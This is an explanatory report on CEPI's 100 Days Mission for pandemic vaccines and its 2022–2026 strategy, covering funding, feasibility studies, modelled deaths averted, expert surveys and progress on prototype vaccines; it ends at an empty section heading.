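# CEPI's 100 Days Mission and Its 2022–2026 Strategy

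## The 100-day goal and CEPI's plan for 2022 to 2026

The 100 Days Mission is the goal of having a safe and effective vaccine authorised, and in large-scale production, within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a partnership that funds the development of vaccines against epidemic diseases, set the goal in early 2021. The first COVID-19 vaccine had just received its first emergency authorisation, 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was released. In June 2021 the Group of Seven (G7) backed the goal and widened it to cover tests and treatments. CEPI built its strategy for 2022 to 2026, known as CEPI 2.0, around the vaccine goal.

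### What CEPI is

CEPI grew out of the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 in West Africa, which killed more than 11,000 people. Scientists had begun work on an Ebola vaccine well before the epidemic, but it stalled in early development for lack of money and political interest. In its programme document for CEPI 2.0, CEPI (2021) says it was created because of that failure. It lists its founders as the governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust (a British medical charity) and the World Economic Forum. They announced the coalition at the Forum's 2017 meeting. Wellcome also counts Germany and Japan as founders.

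CEPI chooses projects to fund and signs contracts with companies and research institutes. It pays in stages, reviewing each project before releasing the next payment. Its board decides on any investment above $5 million, and those above $100 million also need approval from a council of donors. Developers who take the money must agree to supply set quantities to low- and middle-income countries at an affordable price during an outbreak. CEPI also pays for shared groundwork such as animal models, standard laboratory tests and studies of where a disease circulates. By the autumn of 2021 it had put about $2.3 billion into 35 vaccine candidates and this groundwork, most of it for COVID-19.

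CEPI does not run disease surveillance, and it leaves others to buy and distribute finished vaccines. Even COVAX, which distributed COVID-19 vaccines internationally, was a joint effort with the World Health Organization (WHO) and Gavi, the agency that finances vaccines for poorer countries. CEPI can therefore shorten the time between recognising a threat and having a usable vaccine, but it has much less control over how early the threat is recognised or how soon after day 100 doses reach health workers in remote districts.

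### How the goal arose, and when the clock starts

In February 2021 Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, challenged the G7 to cut the time it takes to develop and deploy tests, treatments and vaccines in a health crisis. According to the UK Government's *100 Days Mission First Implementation Report*, he was building on CEPI's target. CEPI (2021) launched its full $3.5 billion plan on 10 March and made the 100-day goal its "moonshot". Britain, which held the G7 presidency, asked an independent group of experts led by the scientist Sir Patrick Vallance to examine the question. The Pandemic Preparedness Partnership's *100 Days Mission to respond to future pandemic threats* (2021), the group's report, appeared on 12 June, during the G7 summit at Carbis Bay. In their communiqué the G7 leaders promised to support science in a mission to shorten the development cycle "from 300 to 100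 days".

CEPI's 100-day goal and the G7's goal of the same name, which people often treat as one, start and end at different points. CEPI counts from when "a pathogen is sequenced and/or the need for a vaccine is recognised" until a vaccine is first available for use. The Pandemic Preparedness Partnership counts from Day Zero, when WHO declares a Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC). By day 100 it wants approved rapid tests, a first set of treatments, and vaccines ready for production at scale.

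For COVID-19, the choice of start date makes a difference of 19 days, since the same vaccine took 307 days counted from the PHEIC and 326 by CEPI's count. The gap could be far larger in another outbreak, because WHO may declare an emergency late or never, and the partnership itself asked for a faster and more nuanced way of declaring one. CEPI's "and/or" is also a problem if scientists sequenced a virus years ago, because only the second trigger then makes sense, and CEPI's wording doesn't specify who does the recognising. In the interview *From pandemic to preparedness*, CEPI's director of strategy, Mark Lucera (2026), gave a third definition, in which the clock starts only after someone has detected and characterised the threat. None of these definitions counts the weeks when a virus spreads unnoticed, though those weeks may determine whether the outbreak becomes a pandemic.

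The G7's scientific advisers also called for a secretariat to track progress. That body, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), is independent and time-limited, and it publishes a yearly review. Its most recent review, the *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), came out in January and covers 2025.

### Prototypes, platforms and trials

Virologists group related viruses into families. The filoviruses include the Ebola viruses and Marburg virus, and the coronaviruses include the ones that cause SARS, MERS and COVID-19. CEPI counts more than 260 viruses, in 27 families, that infect humans. It also cites an estimate that mammals and birds carry 1.6 million undiscovered viral species, of which between 631,000 and 827,000 may be able to infect people. No one can make a vaccine for each of these. The 100-day goal is based on the assumption that viruses in the same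 family are similar enough for work on one to carry over to another.

A prototype vaccine is a vaccine against one representative member of a virus family, made so that developers can adapt it quickly to a new member. Adapting it mostly means changing the antigen, the piece of the virus that the vaccine shows to the immune system. The prototype may work unchanged against a very close relative, and it serves as a template for vaccines against more distant ones. CEPI wants to gather prototype vaccines, antigen designs and supporting data into a vaccine library for each of the more dangerous families.

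The one good precedent is the experimental MERS vaccines, which were the templates for the first COVID-19 vaccines and a large part of why those were developed so fast. CEPI acknowledges that this was lucky, because the pandemic virus came from a family scientists had already studied.

The 100-day goal also depends heavily on vaccine platforms, which are reusable ways of making vaccines. An mRNA vaccine, for example, gives the body's cells genetic instructions for making the antigen, and a viral-vector vaccine uses a harmless virus to carry those instructions into the cells. For each new vaccine, developers swap the antigen and keep most of the rest, including the manufacturing process and the safety record from earlier products. CEPI hopes that regulators who have seen a platform work several times will ask for fewer toxicity studies and concentrate on what is new, as they already do each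 year with seasonal influenza vaccines.

The vaccine must then be tested in people. Phase 1 trials give it to a few dozen volunteers, mainly to check safety. Phase 2 trials involve hundreds, and look at doses and immune responses. Phase 3 trials usually enrol thousands and compare how many people fall ill with and without the vaccine. Phase 3 is slow because researchers have to wait for participants to be exposed to the virus, and more money cannot remove that wait. One way to avoid it is to use a correlate of protection, a measurable immune response (often an antibody level) that predicts whether a vaccinated person is protected. Researchers can measure this in blood samples within weeks, but for a new virus they may not know at the outset which response to measure.

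CEPI's plan for a "safe and effective" vaccine by day 100 relies on emergency authorisation, in which a regulator allows a product to be used in a crisis on less evidence than a full licence requires. Within the 100 days, developers would collect enough data on safety and performance to justify that authorisation, and make enough doses for trials and first use. The larger trials that confirm efficacy would report later, while people were already receiving the vaccine. CEPI maintains that this does not lower any safety threshold or skip the test of efficacy. But because those trials would report after day 100, "effective" in the goal does not mean that a Phase 3 trial has shown the vaccine to prevent disease.

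CEPI estimated that the best practice of 2020, combined with known or highly probable innovations, would cut vaccine development to about 200 days at the theoretical optimum. Reaching 100 days would also require development, manufacturing and use to run in parallel, and preparations to be finished before the outbreak: prototype libraries, tested platforms, safety and dosing data, and factories and trial networks on standby. CEPI 2.0 was meant to fund much of this preparation.

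### What CEPI 2.0 set out to do

The strategy has three aims: to Prepare for known threats, Transform the response to new ones, and Connect the many organisations involved. The November 2021 programme document divides $3.5 billion among these aims, though CEPI labelled the figures preliminary.

| Aim | Budget line | US$ billion | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare (1.7) | End the acute phase of COVID-19 | 0.7 | Two vaccines suited to poorer countries by the end of 2022; two variant-proof candidates with proof of concept in people by the end of 2023 |
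| | Known high-risk pathogens | 0.8 | Two licensed vaccines for priority diseases; two antibody products ready for use in outbreaks |
| | Further coronaviruses | 0.2 | Two broadly protective vaccines assessed in people |
| Transform (1.5) | Prototypes and platforms | 1.0 | Libraries for four viral families with proof of concept in people, and for six more with preclinical proof; two licensed vaccines that use prototypes or new platforms |
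| | Enabling science | 0.4 | Standards, tests and animal models for every priority pathogen |
| | Manufacturing | 0.1 | Three innovations that make production cheaper, faster or closer to an outbreak |
| Connect (0.3) | Financing | 0.0 (rounded) | New funding mechanisms that include vaccine research and development |
| | Coordination | 0.1 | At least three networks expanded or set up |
| | Fair access | 0.2 | Three G20 countries that write access terms into new vaccine funding |

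The plan's largest budget item was $1 billion for prototypes and platforms, the part most directly tied to the 100-day goal. CEPI envisaged libraries for up to ten viral families, each with vaccine candidates against as many as 10 to 15 viruses. Even if CEPI built all ten, 17 of the 27 families would still lack a CEPI library, and it hoped to split the work with the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases.

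Manufacturing received a tenth of that sum. The money was for inventions, such as a transportable mRNA "printer", and would not have bought enough standing factory capacity for a pandemic. Meeting the G7's requirement that vaccines be ready for production at scale therefore depends mostly on governments and industry.

For known threats, CEPI planned to continue its work on Lassa fever, MERS, Nipah, Rift Valley fever and chikungunya, and perhaps to add two more diseases. It planned little work on Ebola. Two Ebola vaccines were already licensed, and CEPI undertook to finish some trials of them. It would also "continue to evaluate" whether other filoviruses posed a threat and consider funding programmes on them. Bundibugyo virus, which caused the 2026 Ebola epidemic, is a filovirus.

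### The money

CEPI budgeted $3.6 billion for the plan and sought to raise $3.5 billion of it, expecting funds left over from its first strategy to cover the difference. Donors had already pledged $220 million, which left about $3.3 billion to raise.

The replenishment summit of March 2022 raised $1.535 billion, or 44 per cent of the headline request. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome had each pledged $150 million beforehand, according to Wellcome's *$300 million invested in vaccine innovations to end Covid-19*. Among governments, the United States pledged $150 million, Norway $111 million, Germany $87 million and Australia $74 million, according to Devex's *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment*. Japan and Britain pledged more, at $300 million and £160 million respectively. Saudi Arabia and Canada, which had previously given $150 million and $88.8 million, were not on the list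 of donors. A Canadian spokesperson told Devex that the government was still considering the request.

Donors later committed more funding. CEPI's investor table of 29 April 2026 shows $2.107 billion for CEPI 2.0, of which $1.702 billion is core funding and $405 million is for COVID-19 vaccines. The difference between this total and the summit's does not measure new money, because the summit figure adds up pledges announced by a certain day in March 2022, while the investor table is a running account of signed agreements and outstanding pledges. The December 2023 edition of the table also counted some contributions to COVID-19 work in 2021 as down payments on the new strategy (CEPI, 2024). Donors also pledge in their own currencies, so the dollar value of a pledge depends on the exchange rate used.

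As a rough check, the $2.107 billion is 60 per cent of the $3.5 billion budget. Excluding COVID-19 from both, core funding is 61 per cent of the budget without its $0.7 billion line for ending the acute phase. The total had reached $2.000 billion in December 2023 and rose by only about 5 per cent in the following 28 months. CEPI set its targets for the full budget, so the shortfall matters when judging how many of them it met.

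The Gates Foundation accounts for $155 million of the CEPI 2.0 total, around 7 per cent, and for $275 million since CEPI began. Wellcome gave more to CEPI 2.0, with $192 million in the December 2023 table, and governments supplied most of the rest.

CEPI is now raising money for its next strategy, CEPI 3.0, which runs from 2027 to 2031. It puts the cost at $3.6 billion and says it has $1.1 billion secured and committed, so it is appealing for the remaining $2.5 billion. On 21 September 2026 CEPI (2026) announced pledges worth $240 million, a little under a tenth of the appeal. Norway promised $106 million, close to its 2022 pledge, and Britain promised up to $134 million (£100 million). Ethiopia also committed to keep contributing. CEPI has also announced support from Singapore and €73.7 million from the European Union. The EU money keeps its annual contribution at the current level, but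 it covers 2026 and 2027, so part of it belongs to the old strategy.

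## What timeline studies, models and expert surveys say about feasibility

The most detailed case that a 100-day vaccine is possible comes from a study CEPI carried out with the consultancy McKinsey. *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (Saville, Cramer and colleagues, 2022) presented it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March, and CEPI's full report of the same title (2022) followed in November. The researchers reconstructed the development of ten COVID-19 vaccines and interviewed 46 people, half of them from vaccine developers, about what could have gone faster.

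### Where the 326 days went

The fastest of the ten, from Pfizer and BioNTech, took 326 days from the release of the virus's genome on 11 January 2020 to British authorisation on 2 December. The first volunteer received a dose on day 103, when a 100-day vaccine would already have been in use. Early trials comparing several candidates and doses took the next 95 days. Phase 3 began on day 198, and that trial and the regulator's review took the remaining 128 days.

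The first COVID-19 vaccines were already developed very fast. Their phase 3 trials took about four months, compared with the usual 26 to 48, and regulators reviewed them in less than one month instead of about a year. Developers also lost less than three weeks to handovers and committee decisions between stages in 2020, compared with around 12 months normally.

Moderna's experience suggests that faster laboratory work alone saves little time. The company made its first batches 42 days after the genome came out and dosed its first volunteer on day 65, more than five weeks before Pfizer. But it ran Phase 1 and Phase 2 as separate trials, which took 19 weeks, compared with about 13 weeks for Pfizer. The two companies started Phase 3 on the same day, and Moderna's authorisation came 16 days after Pfizer's.

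CEPI then estimated how fast a developer could go by matching the best performance at every stage. It arrived at 250 to 300 days for a virus with a known relative, using a platform already in use and with a Phase 3 trial required before authorisation. This is more cautious than the 200 days in CEPI's 2021 plan, which also counted on future innovations. Asterisk's *From Warp Speed to 100 Days* reasonably concludes that 326 days was close to optimal under the existing system. Reaching 100 days requires changing that system, above all what regulators require before they authorise a vaccine.

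### The 100-day pathway

| Stage | Pfizer–BioNTech in 2020 | Best practice, with Phase 3 | 100-day pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome to first volunteer | 103 days | 5–7 weeks | About 30 days |
| Phases 1 and 2 | 95 days | 13–15 weeks | Skipped, using earlier data on the prototype and platform |
| Phase 3, or a substitute for it | 128 days, including review | 15 weeks | About 60 days |
| Filing and review | Included above | 3 weeks | About 10 days |

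The first 30 days depend on having a prototype vaccine against a close relative of the new pathogen. Designing the new version might then take two days. Laboratories would spend about five weeks adapting the tests that measure immune responses, while factories made the first clinical batches. Developers normally complete animal toxicology studies before the first human trial, but here they would run the two together and rely on existing data from the prototype. Starting large-scale manufacturing at the same time, before anyone knows whether the vaccine works, would save roughly another two months.

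For the next 60 days, developers would test one or two doses in a rapidly growing group of volunteers. They could skip the usual search for a safe dose only if someone had already done it for the prototype. For this reason, Bennett and Embry (2025), in *Preparing for the 100 days mission*, want vaccine libraries to reach Phase 1/2 trials in advance. The vaccine would also have to work, or show that it is likely to work, after a single dose. A second dose four weeks later, plus two weeks for the immune response to build, would take 42 of the 60 days.

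The last ten days are for the regulator, who would already have been reading the data as they came in. Hacker and Batolar's *Rethinking regulation to face future pandemic threats* describes a rehearsal in which officials had hours to decide on trial approvals, data sharing and imports during an imaginary outbreak in rural India. Such exercises can expose slow procedures, but they can't test how a regulator would judge thin evidence on a real vaccine under real political pressure.

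To meet the 100-day target on this schedule, every step has to go about as fast as CEPI thinks it can. The more detailed version in CEPI's appendix allows five to seven weeks for the first step, eight weeks for the trial and one to two weeks for review, which adds up to between 98 and 119 days.

It also works only for some viruses. CEPI's example of a 100-day case is a hypothetical SARS-CoV-3, from what is now one of the best-studied virus families. If earlier data could not replace the Phase 1 and 2 trials, CEPI expects 150 to 180 days. If developers also needed a normal two-dose Phase 3 trial, it expects 200 to 230. Some viruses may never have a vaccine, and decades of work on HIV have not produced one.

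The estimates of time saved come mostly from interviews with industry experts, and CEPI's own specialists decided on the theoretical minimum. CEPI acknowledges both points and adds that synchronising the separate steps will take a great deal of preparation. Well-informed people, many with a stake in the goal, consider the schedule possible, but nobody had carried it out from start to finish when it was drawn up.

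### What a 100-day vaccine would have been worth

A vaccine in April 2020 would have arrived when the world had recorded just over 2 million COVID-19 cases, compared with almost 70 million by December, according to CEPI's *What will it take?* (2022). *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many lives the earlier vaccine would have saved. CEPI commissioned and helped fund the study, and one author is an unpaid member of CEPI's scientific advisory board. The authors state that they had full freedom over the study's design.

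The team, based mainly at Imperial College London, used a standard epidemic model that tracks people as they move from susceptible to exposed, infectious and recovered. They fitted it to excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) in 180 countries and territories, excluding China. They used the fit to estimate how easily the virus would have spread in each country at each point if nobody had been immune. This estimate reflects lockdowns and people's behaviour as well as the virus itself. They then simulated the pandemic to the end of 2021 with vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 232 days earlier than it really did.

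In the main scenario, the earlier start would have averted an estimated 8.33 million deaths (95 per cent credible interval 7.70 to 8.68 million), or 57 per cent of excess deaths in the period. This scenario keeps each country's actual roll-out, including its delays and shortages, but starts it earlier. In a more generous scenario, every country starts on 20 April and never runs out of doses, and stronger health systems and distribution allow each to vaccinate 40 per cent of its people in the first year. The estimate of deaths averted then rises to 11.01 million.

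Both figures assume that governments keep their restrictions in place for as long as they really did. That is hard to believe with vaccines arriving so early, and the study calls the 11.01 million scenario unlikely for this reason. It therefore includes two other scenarios. In one, rich countries lift restrictions over two months once they have vaccinated 80 per cent of adults, and other countries do the same once they have vaccinated 80 per cent of over-60s. In the other, countries reopen schools after reaching the over-60s target, then lift the remaining restrictions over the following six months.

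| How countries lift restrictions | Deaths averted with a faster vaccine alone | With more manufacturing and stronger health systems too |
|---|---|---|
| As they did in reality | 8.33 million | 11.01 million |
| Schools first, the rest over six months | 7.12 million | 10.30 million |
| Over two months | 5.76 million | 9.20 million |

The lower two rows are probably the better guide to what would have happened. In the two-month scenario, the faster vaccine alone would also have cut restrictions by about 70 days in the average country.

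The model's supply assumption is demanding. In reality, countries had given 100 million doses by 31 January 2021 and a billion by 24 April, according to the timeline in the Center for Health Security's *Navigating the World that COVID-19 Made* (2023). This was possible partly because manufacturers spent much of 2020 building up production while trials were still running. AstraZeneca, for example, started commercial-scale manufacturing in early summer. Moving the same roll-out forward by 232 days requires that capacity to be ready by day 100, even in the scenario without extra investment in manufacturing. In the model, the April 2020 vaccine is also as effective as the vaccines people actually received, most of which had been through large trials first.

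None of this shows whether the goal is achievable. The model assumes a vaccine is ready on day 100, so its estimate of 8.33 million would be the same whether the chance of having one was 90 per cent or one per cent. The analytics company Airfinity's estimate that 100-day vaccines would cut the chance of another pandemic as bad as COVID-19 within ten years from 27.5 to 8.1 per cent also assumes the vaccines exist. These figures are a good reason to fund the attempt, but anyone deciding how much to rely on the plan needs evidence of how likely it is to succeed.

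### What experts expected

Pencelli, Clemens and colleagues (2025), in *Pandemic preparedness and response*, surveyed specialists in vaccines and public health between September and November 2023. Of the 116 people invited, 85 replied. Of these, 34 per cent believed the mission would succeed, 46 per cent were sceptical and 19 per cent were neutral. Belief that it would succeed was more common among respondents from low- and middle-income countries (52 per cent) than among those from high-income countries (26 per cent).

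That gap is weak evidence of a real difference, because the second group had only 27 people and each person's answer moves its result by almost four percentage points. Its members also had less experience on average and were more likely to work for governments or national vaccine advisory groups. The researchers chose all the participants for their publications and roles in professional networks, and did not compare the two groups statistically.

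CEPI staff helped to prepare and validate the questionnaire, and each invitation came with a summary of the mission. Any resulting bias was presumably towards optimism, which makes the scepticism more striking. A more serious problem is that respondents judged the mission as a whole. They had no obvious way to say that 100 days was realistic for a new coronavirus but hopeless for a virus from a neglected family, although by CEPI's own analysis feasibility depends heavily on the virus family.

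The questions about particular tasks are more useful. Ninety-four per cent of respondents thought that finding early biological markers to serve as correlates of protection within 100 days would be difficult, if not impossible, and that the mission should give this work lower priority. Eighty-four per cent considered a lasting global manufacturing network difficult, mainly because of unreliable funding and the risk of factories standing idle between pandemics. By the paper's own account, however, the survey lacked manufacturing specialists. Respondents were more hopeful about surveillance, trial networks and prototype libraries, though fewer than half called any one of these technically feasible. All 85 respondents were worried about funding.

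### What a regulator would know on day 100

The 94 per cent figure matters because the fast route to authorisation relies on immune markers. On day 100 a regulator would have measurements of volunteers' immune responses, at most about two months of safety data on the new vaccine, and the safety record of earlier vaccines on the same platform. Several experts in Pencelli and colleagues' survey objected that efficacy data cannot exist by then, and wanted agreement in advance on the minimum evidence for a roll-out.

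CEPI's partial answer is that a single-dose trial could measure efficacy in eight weeks during a raging pandemic. Enrolment would take one to two weeks. Researchers would wait at least two more weeks before counting infections, then at least another week for symptoms and two or more for hospital admissions. Analysis would take about a week. But Pfizer took 54 days to enrol 30,000 people in 2020, even with a worldwide network of trial sites. The eight-week trial also needs many cases where the volunteers live, so it works best when the outbreak is already out of control.

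Otherwise the regulator has to infer protection from the immune response. Scientists could do much of the work before an outbreak by identifying the relevant immune markers for a prototype, so the task differs slightly from the one the 94 per cent had in mind. They would still have to show that a marker predicts protection against the new virus, and CEPI concedes that scientists can extrapolate only to a limited extent even between variants of the same virus.

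In the summer of 2020, China and Russia authorised vaccines on safety and immune data alone, and CEPI found no evident harm. But the earliest of these authorisations, for Sinopharm's vaccine, came on day 193, so waiting for efficacy data explains only part of the delay. No regulator that WHO classes as stringent did the same, and WHO did not list the Sinopharm vaccine for emergency use until almost ten months after China authorised it. A vaccine authorised by day 100 on immune data could meet the same resistance abroad.

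The objection is mostly right, and CEPI implicitly accepts it by planning to limit the first authorisation to the people at highest risk. Most people would have to wait for more evidence. An unproven vaccine that produces a good immune response may well be worth having for a health worker facing a disease that kills a third of its victims, but probably not for a healthy young person facing a milder one.

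Safety is harder to reason about, because ordinary trials can also easily miss very rare harms, the most familiar worry. A side effect that affects one vaccinated person in 100,000 has only a one-in-five chance of appearing even once among 22,000 vaccinated people, about the number in Pfizer's Phase 3 trial. The bigger loss under the 100-day plan is in detecting moderately rare harms. A side effect that affects one person in 5,000 would almost certainly appear in a trial of Pfizer's size, but has less than a one-in-five chance of appearing among 1,000 vaccinated people. A short trial of any size would also miss harms that take six months to develop.

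CEPI would rely on safety data from the platform, vaccinate high-risk groups first and keep monitoring people after authorisation. Platform data are good evidence about ingredients that stay the same from one vaccine to the next. They are much weaker evidence about the new antigen, particularly about whether the vaccine might make a later infection worse, a known danger called vaccine-enhanced disease. Monitoring is weakest in poorer countries, where CEPI thinks new diseases are most likely to emerge. CEPI insists that the plan should go ahead only with the right safeguards, but its study did not aim to weigh speed against safety and efficacy, and CEPI says this still needs to be done for different levels of risk.

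### When to start

Many of the survey's respondents found Day Zero unclear. Their suggestions for when the 100 days should start included the publication of a fast-growing pathogen's genome, continuous spread between people, and an uncontrollable outbreak that kills more than one per cent of patients. These events could occur weeks apart in the same outbreak. Most respondents wanted WHO to declare Day Zero, but over half thought it should not decide alone.

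CEPI's reply is to start early and treat 100 days as the default goal for any potentially serious outbreak, then slow down or stop if the threat turns out to be smaller. Scientists could then begin work without waiting for a formal declaration, and even a false start would produce useful data and test the system. This is a sensible but partial answer. CEPI also wants governments to agree in advance on triggers for releasing emergency money, and a trigger for spending hundreds of millions of dollars has to be precise. Without one, manufacturers may still be waiting for contracts after the 100 days have officially begun.

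### Whether speed would help poorer countries

*100-Day Mission for Future Pandemic Vaccines* (Hernandez-Ruiz, Lopatynsky-Reyes and colleagues, 2025) warns that the mission could widen existing disparities unless it includes under-resourced regions from the outset. It adds that low- and middle-income countries still largely lack vaccine libraries. In Pencelli and colleagues' survey, 63 per cent of experts from high-income countries doubted that the mission would make access more equal, citing reasons including vaccine nationalism and industry greed. Fifty-six per cent of those from low- and middle-income countries thought it would help.

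CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* presents speed as a form of equity, since faster vaccines should mean smaller outbreaks. The Imperial model gives this some support. It estimates that, even with the unequal roll-out of the real pandemic, faster vaccines would have averted 8.33 million deaths, 4.80 million of them in lower-middle-income countries. Many of these countries got their vaccines too late for the Delta wave of 2021. The poorest countries gain much less, at 0.41 deaths averted per 1,000 people against 1.32 worldwide, which Barnsley and colleagues attribute partly to their younger populations. Speed alone would also leave many avoidable deaths, since better manufacturing and health systems would avert another 2.68 million worldwide, almost a third more.

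CEPI's other reply is to point to the supply and price terms in its contracts with developers. These terms are useful because a company is more likely to agree to them before it has a product that every government wants. But they cover only the developers CEPI funds, and they do not bind the governments of the countries where the factories are. At the end of 2021, over 40 countries had still not reached COVAX's target of vaccinating 20 per cent of their people, though by late 2022 COVAX had delivered more than 1.84 billion doses to 146 countries. CEPI attributes COVAX's difficulties to a lack of early money, export bans and trouble scaling up production, none of which a supply clause solves. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, has proposed a "second 100 days mission" to get vaccines made, bought and distributed at scale by day 200, and CEPI accepts that much of the preparation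 would have to start during the first 100 days.

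## What laboratory work and trials have delivered on prototype vaccines

How soon a vaccine could be ready depends mostly on how much work scientists have already done on related viruses. *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing* (Kim, Sabet-Azad et al., 2025), a paper by CEPI staff, sets out three timelines on this basis. The 100-day timeline requires an existing vaccine against a closely related virus, with a known dose and safety record. If few or no people have received the antigen, development takes at least 150 to 180 days, and if the virus is unrelated to any prototype, it takes at least 200 to 230. By that measure, CEPI 2.0 succeeded to the extent that it moved viral families into the 100-day group.

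### How a vaccine library works

A vaccine library is mostly information. CEPI's *Disease X*, named after the term for a dangerous pathogen that nobody has encountered yet, describes a knowledge base of genetic sequences, key viral proteins and design software.

To build a prototype vaccine, CEPI first ranks viral families by how likely they are to produce a dangerous new virus. It considers how readily viruses in each family jump from animals to people, how they spread and how fast they mutate. Experts then choose representative viruses from each family, including some that so far infect only animals.

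For each virus, scientists look for the right antigen, usually the surface protein that the virus uses to enter cells, because antibodies that bind to it can block infection. Such proteins often change shape as the virus enters, and antibodies against the later shape may be useless, so scientists alter the protein to hold it in its earlier shape. They insert the genetic code for the altered protein into a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that is easy to store and copy, and check that known antibodies bind to the resulting protein.

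Developers put only some designs on a platform such as mRNA and test these "exemplar" vaccines in animals and sometimes in people. CEPI wants a full prototype vaccine for one virus in the family, with extensive animal studies and Phase 1 and 2 trials. The library keeps the designs and results, along with the laboratory tests and animal models used. When a new virus appears, scientists sequence it, find its nearest relative in the library, make the matching changes to the new virus's antigen and put that antigen on the same platform.

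A vaccine library has many designs, fewer exemplars and perhaps one well-tested prototype per virus family. A vaccine against a new virus could be ready in 100 days if the virus resembles the prototype, but would take at least 50 days longer if it resembles only an untested design.

### The coronavirus head start and its limits

Before the pandemic, CEPI had put more than $140 million into MERS work, including four vaccine candidates. CEPI launched its first three programmes against the new virus on 23 January 2020, when the world had 581 confirmed COVID-19 cases. It also switched four MERS projects to COVID-19, including the University of Oxford's.

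The antigen design was the most useful thing COVID-19 vaccine developers inherited. Research on RSV, a common cause of lung infections in babies, had shown that the most powerful antibodies recognise its surface protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. Scientists working on MERS then found they could lock that virus's spike protein in the equivalent shape by replacing two of its amino acids with prolines, which are stiffer. The same two changes worked on the spike of the COVID-19 virus. Pfizer and Moderna both used them, so neither had to spend months designing an antigen.

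The head start did not let any developer skip a trial. Oxford had already tested its MERS vaccine in people, but it still had to run early trials of the COVID-19 version. It gave the first volunteer a dose on 23 April 2020, the same day as Pfizer and its partner BioNTech. COVID-19 is good evidence that a prototype speeds up design, but much weaker evidence for the larger time saving in the 100-day plan, which comes from replacing the early trials with data on a related virus.

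Applying MERS research to COVID-19 vaccines was unusually easy because the two viruses belong to the same genus, a closer relationship than a shared family, and scientists already knew which protein mattered. Paramyxoviruses are a harder test. Doctors have had an excellent measles vaccine for some 60 years, but there is no licensed human vaccine for Nipah, which belongs to the same family. The first Nipah vaccine to enter human trials was based on a licensed horse vaccine for Hendra virus, a much closer relative of Nipah than measles is. In its July 2024 stocktake, CEPI was more confident about a new coronavirus or poxvirus than about a new paramyxovirus, because the paramyxovirus family is so large and diverse.

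Developers cannot copy a vaccine design within a virus family if nobody knows which antigen protects against any of its members. Even knowing the antigen may not be enough. Antibodies against one type of dengue virus can make a later infection with another type worse, so swapping antigens between related viruses could be dangerous. CEPI also wants several vaccine platforms because it accepts that mRNA may not work for every family.

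### What CEPI's candidates have achieved

By the end of 2026, CEPI aimed to have two licensed vaccines against known diseases, two more in Phase 3, and four through Phase 2 with a reserve of doses ready for an outbreak. The table shows how far its most advanced vaccine against each of its five main target diseases has come. Phase 2a is the early part of Phase 2.

| Disease (viral family) | Stage in late 2021 | Latest stage | Aim for 2031 |
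|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya (togaviruses) | Phase 3 | Licensed | Wider use in poorer countries |
| Lassa fever (arenaviruses) | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | First licence |
| Nipah (paramyxoviruses) | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 2a, with a reserve |
| MERS (coronaviruses) | Phase 2 | Phase 2 | Phase 2a, with a reserve |
| Rift Valley fever (phenuiviruses) | Animal studies | Phase 2 | Phase 2a, with a reserve |

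CEPI has made progress on vaccines for diseases that companies had mostly ignored. Its Lassa, Nipah and MERS vaccines were the first against those viruses to reach Phase 2 trials, though the MERS vaccine did so in August 2021, before CEPI 2.0 began. CEPI's *New vaccines for a safer world* (2025) reports that its Rift Valley fever vaccine was the first to enter Phase 2 in a region where the disease circulates.

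It is still well short of the target. The 2026 plan adds up to eight vaccines at Phase 2 or beyond. If CEPI achieves everything in the last column, it will have two licensed vaccines and three that have reached Phase 2a, and it will have taken five years longer. CEPI says some vaccines may go further if there is demand and a partner willing to share the cost. CEPI received only about 60 per cent of the money it had budgeted for, which explains part of the gap. The difficulty of running trials against rare, sporadic diseases probably explains some of the rest.

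The licensed chikungunya vaccine comes from the French company Valneva. In return for its funding, CEPI obtained a promise of supply to poorer countries in an outbreak, a free "virtual" stockpile of 200,000 doses, and the transfer of manufacturing technology to Brazil's Instituto Butantan. The US regulator licensed the vaccine in 2023 based on antibody levels, without a trial showing that it prevented disease, which is the kind of evidence a 100-day vaccine would need. The example is also a warning, because the regulator suspended the licence in August 2025 after reports of serious side effects. The vaccine is a weakened live chikungunya virus, so developers can't swap in another virus's antigen as they can with mRNA, and it therefore does much less for the 100-day goal than for people at risk of chikungunya.

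The reserves may matter sooner than the licences. An investigational reserve is a stock of unlicensed vaccine that doctors can use in a trial as soon as an outbreak begins. The doses in the Rift Valley fever reserve took 16 days to produce. Kim and colleagues allow six weeks for doses in the 100-day case, but that also includes testing and releasing them.

CEPI also supports work on filoviruses and poxviruses, so it has at least one prototype pathogen in seven families. Vaccines against some filoviruses and poxviruses were licensed before CEPI 2.0 began, but a vaccine licensed against one virus is not guaranteed to protect against others in its family. The two Ebola vaccines are licensed against the Zaire species, which did not cause the 2026 epidemic.

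Two consultancies, Itad and Market Access Africa, evaluated CEPI 2.0 at its halfway point in 2024. In its response, CEPI (2025) reports that they praised its vaccine programmes and its networks of laboratories and manufacturers, but expected delays to some goals. CEPI agreed to their request to rewrite the way it measures progress. It only partly agreed to define its role more clearly, arguing that a narrow role would have kept it from doing as much against COVID-19. It also agreed to reconsider, for each disease, whether to aim for a licensed vaccine or one that has completed Phase 2.

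According to the same response, CEPI had spent about $1.4 billion on COVID-19 since it began, nearly $600 million on priority diseases and broadly protective coronavirus vaccines, and just over $100 million on Disease X. The 2021 plan had budgeted $1 billion for prototypes and platforms over five years. The categories don't match exactly, since a Lassa vaccine is also a prototype for other arenaviruses. Even so, work aimed specifically at unknown viruses had received surprisingly little by the middle of the strategy, given that the strategy was built around them.

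CEPI approved its revised indicators in December 2025, with one year of the strategy left (CEPI, 2026). Some revision was reasonable, because the originals relied on guesses made during the pandemic about cost and timing. But anyone judging CEPI 2.0 should also use the original targets, because donors saw those when they pledged.

### Keeping a platform warm

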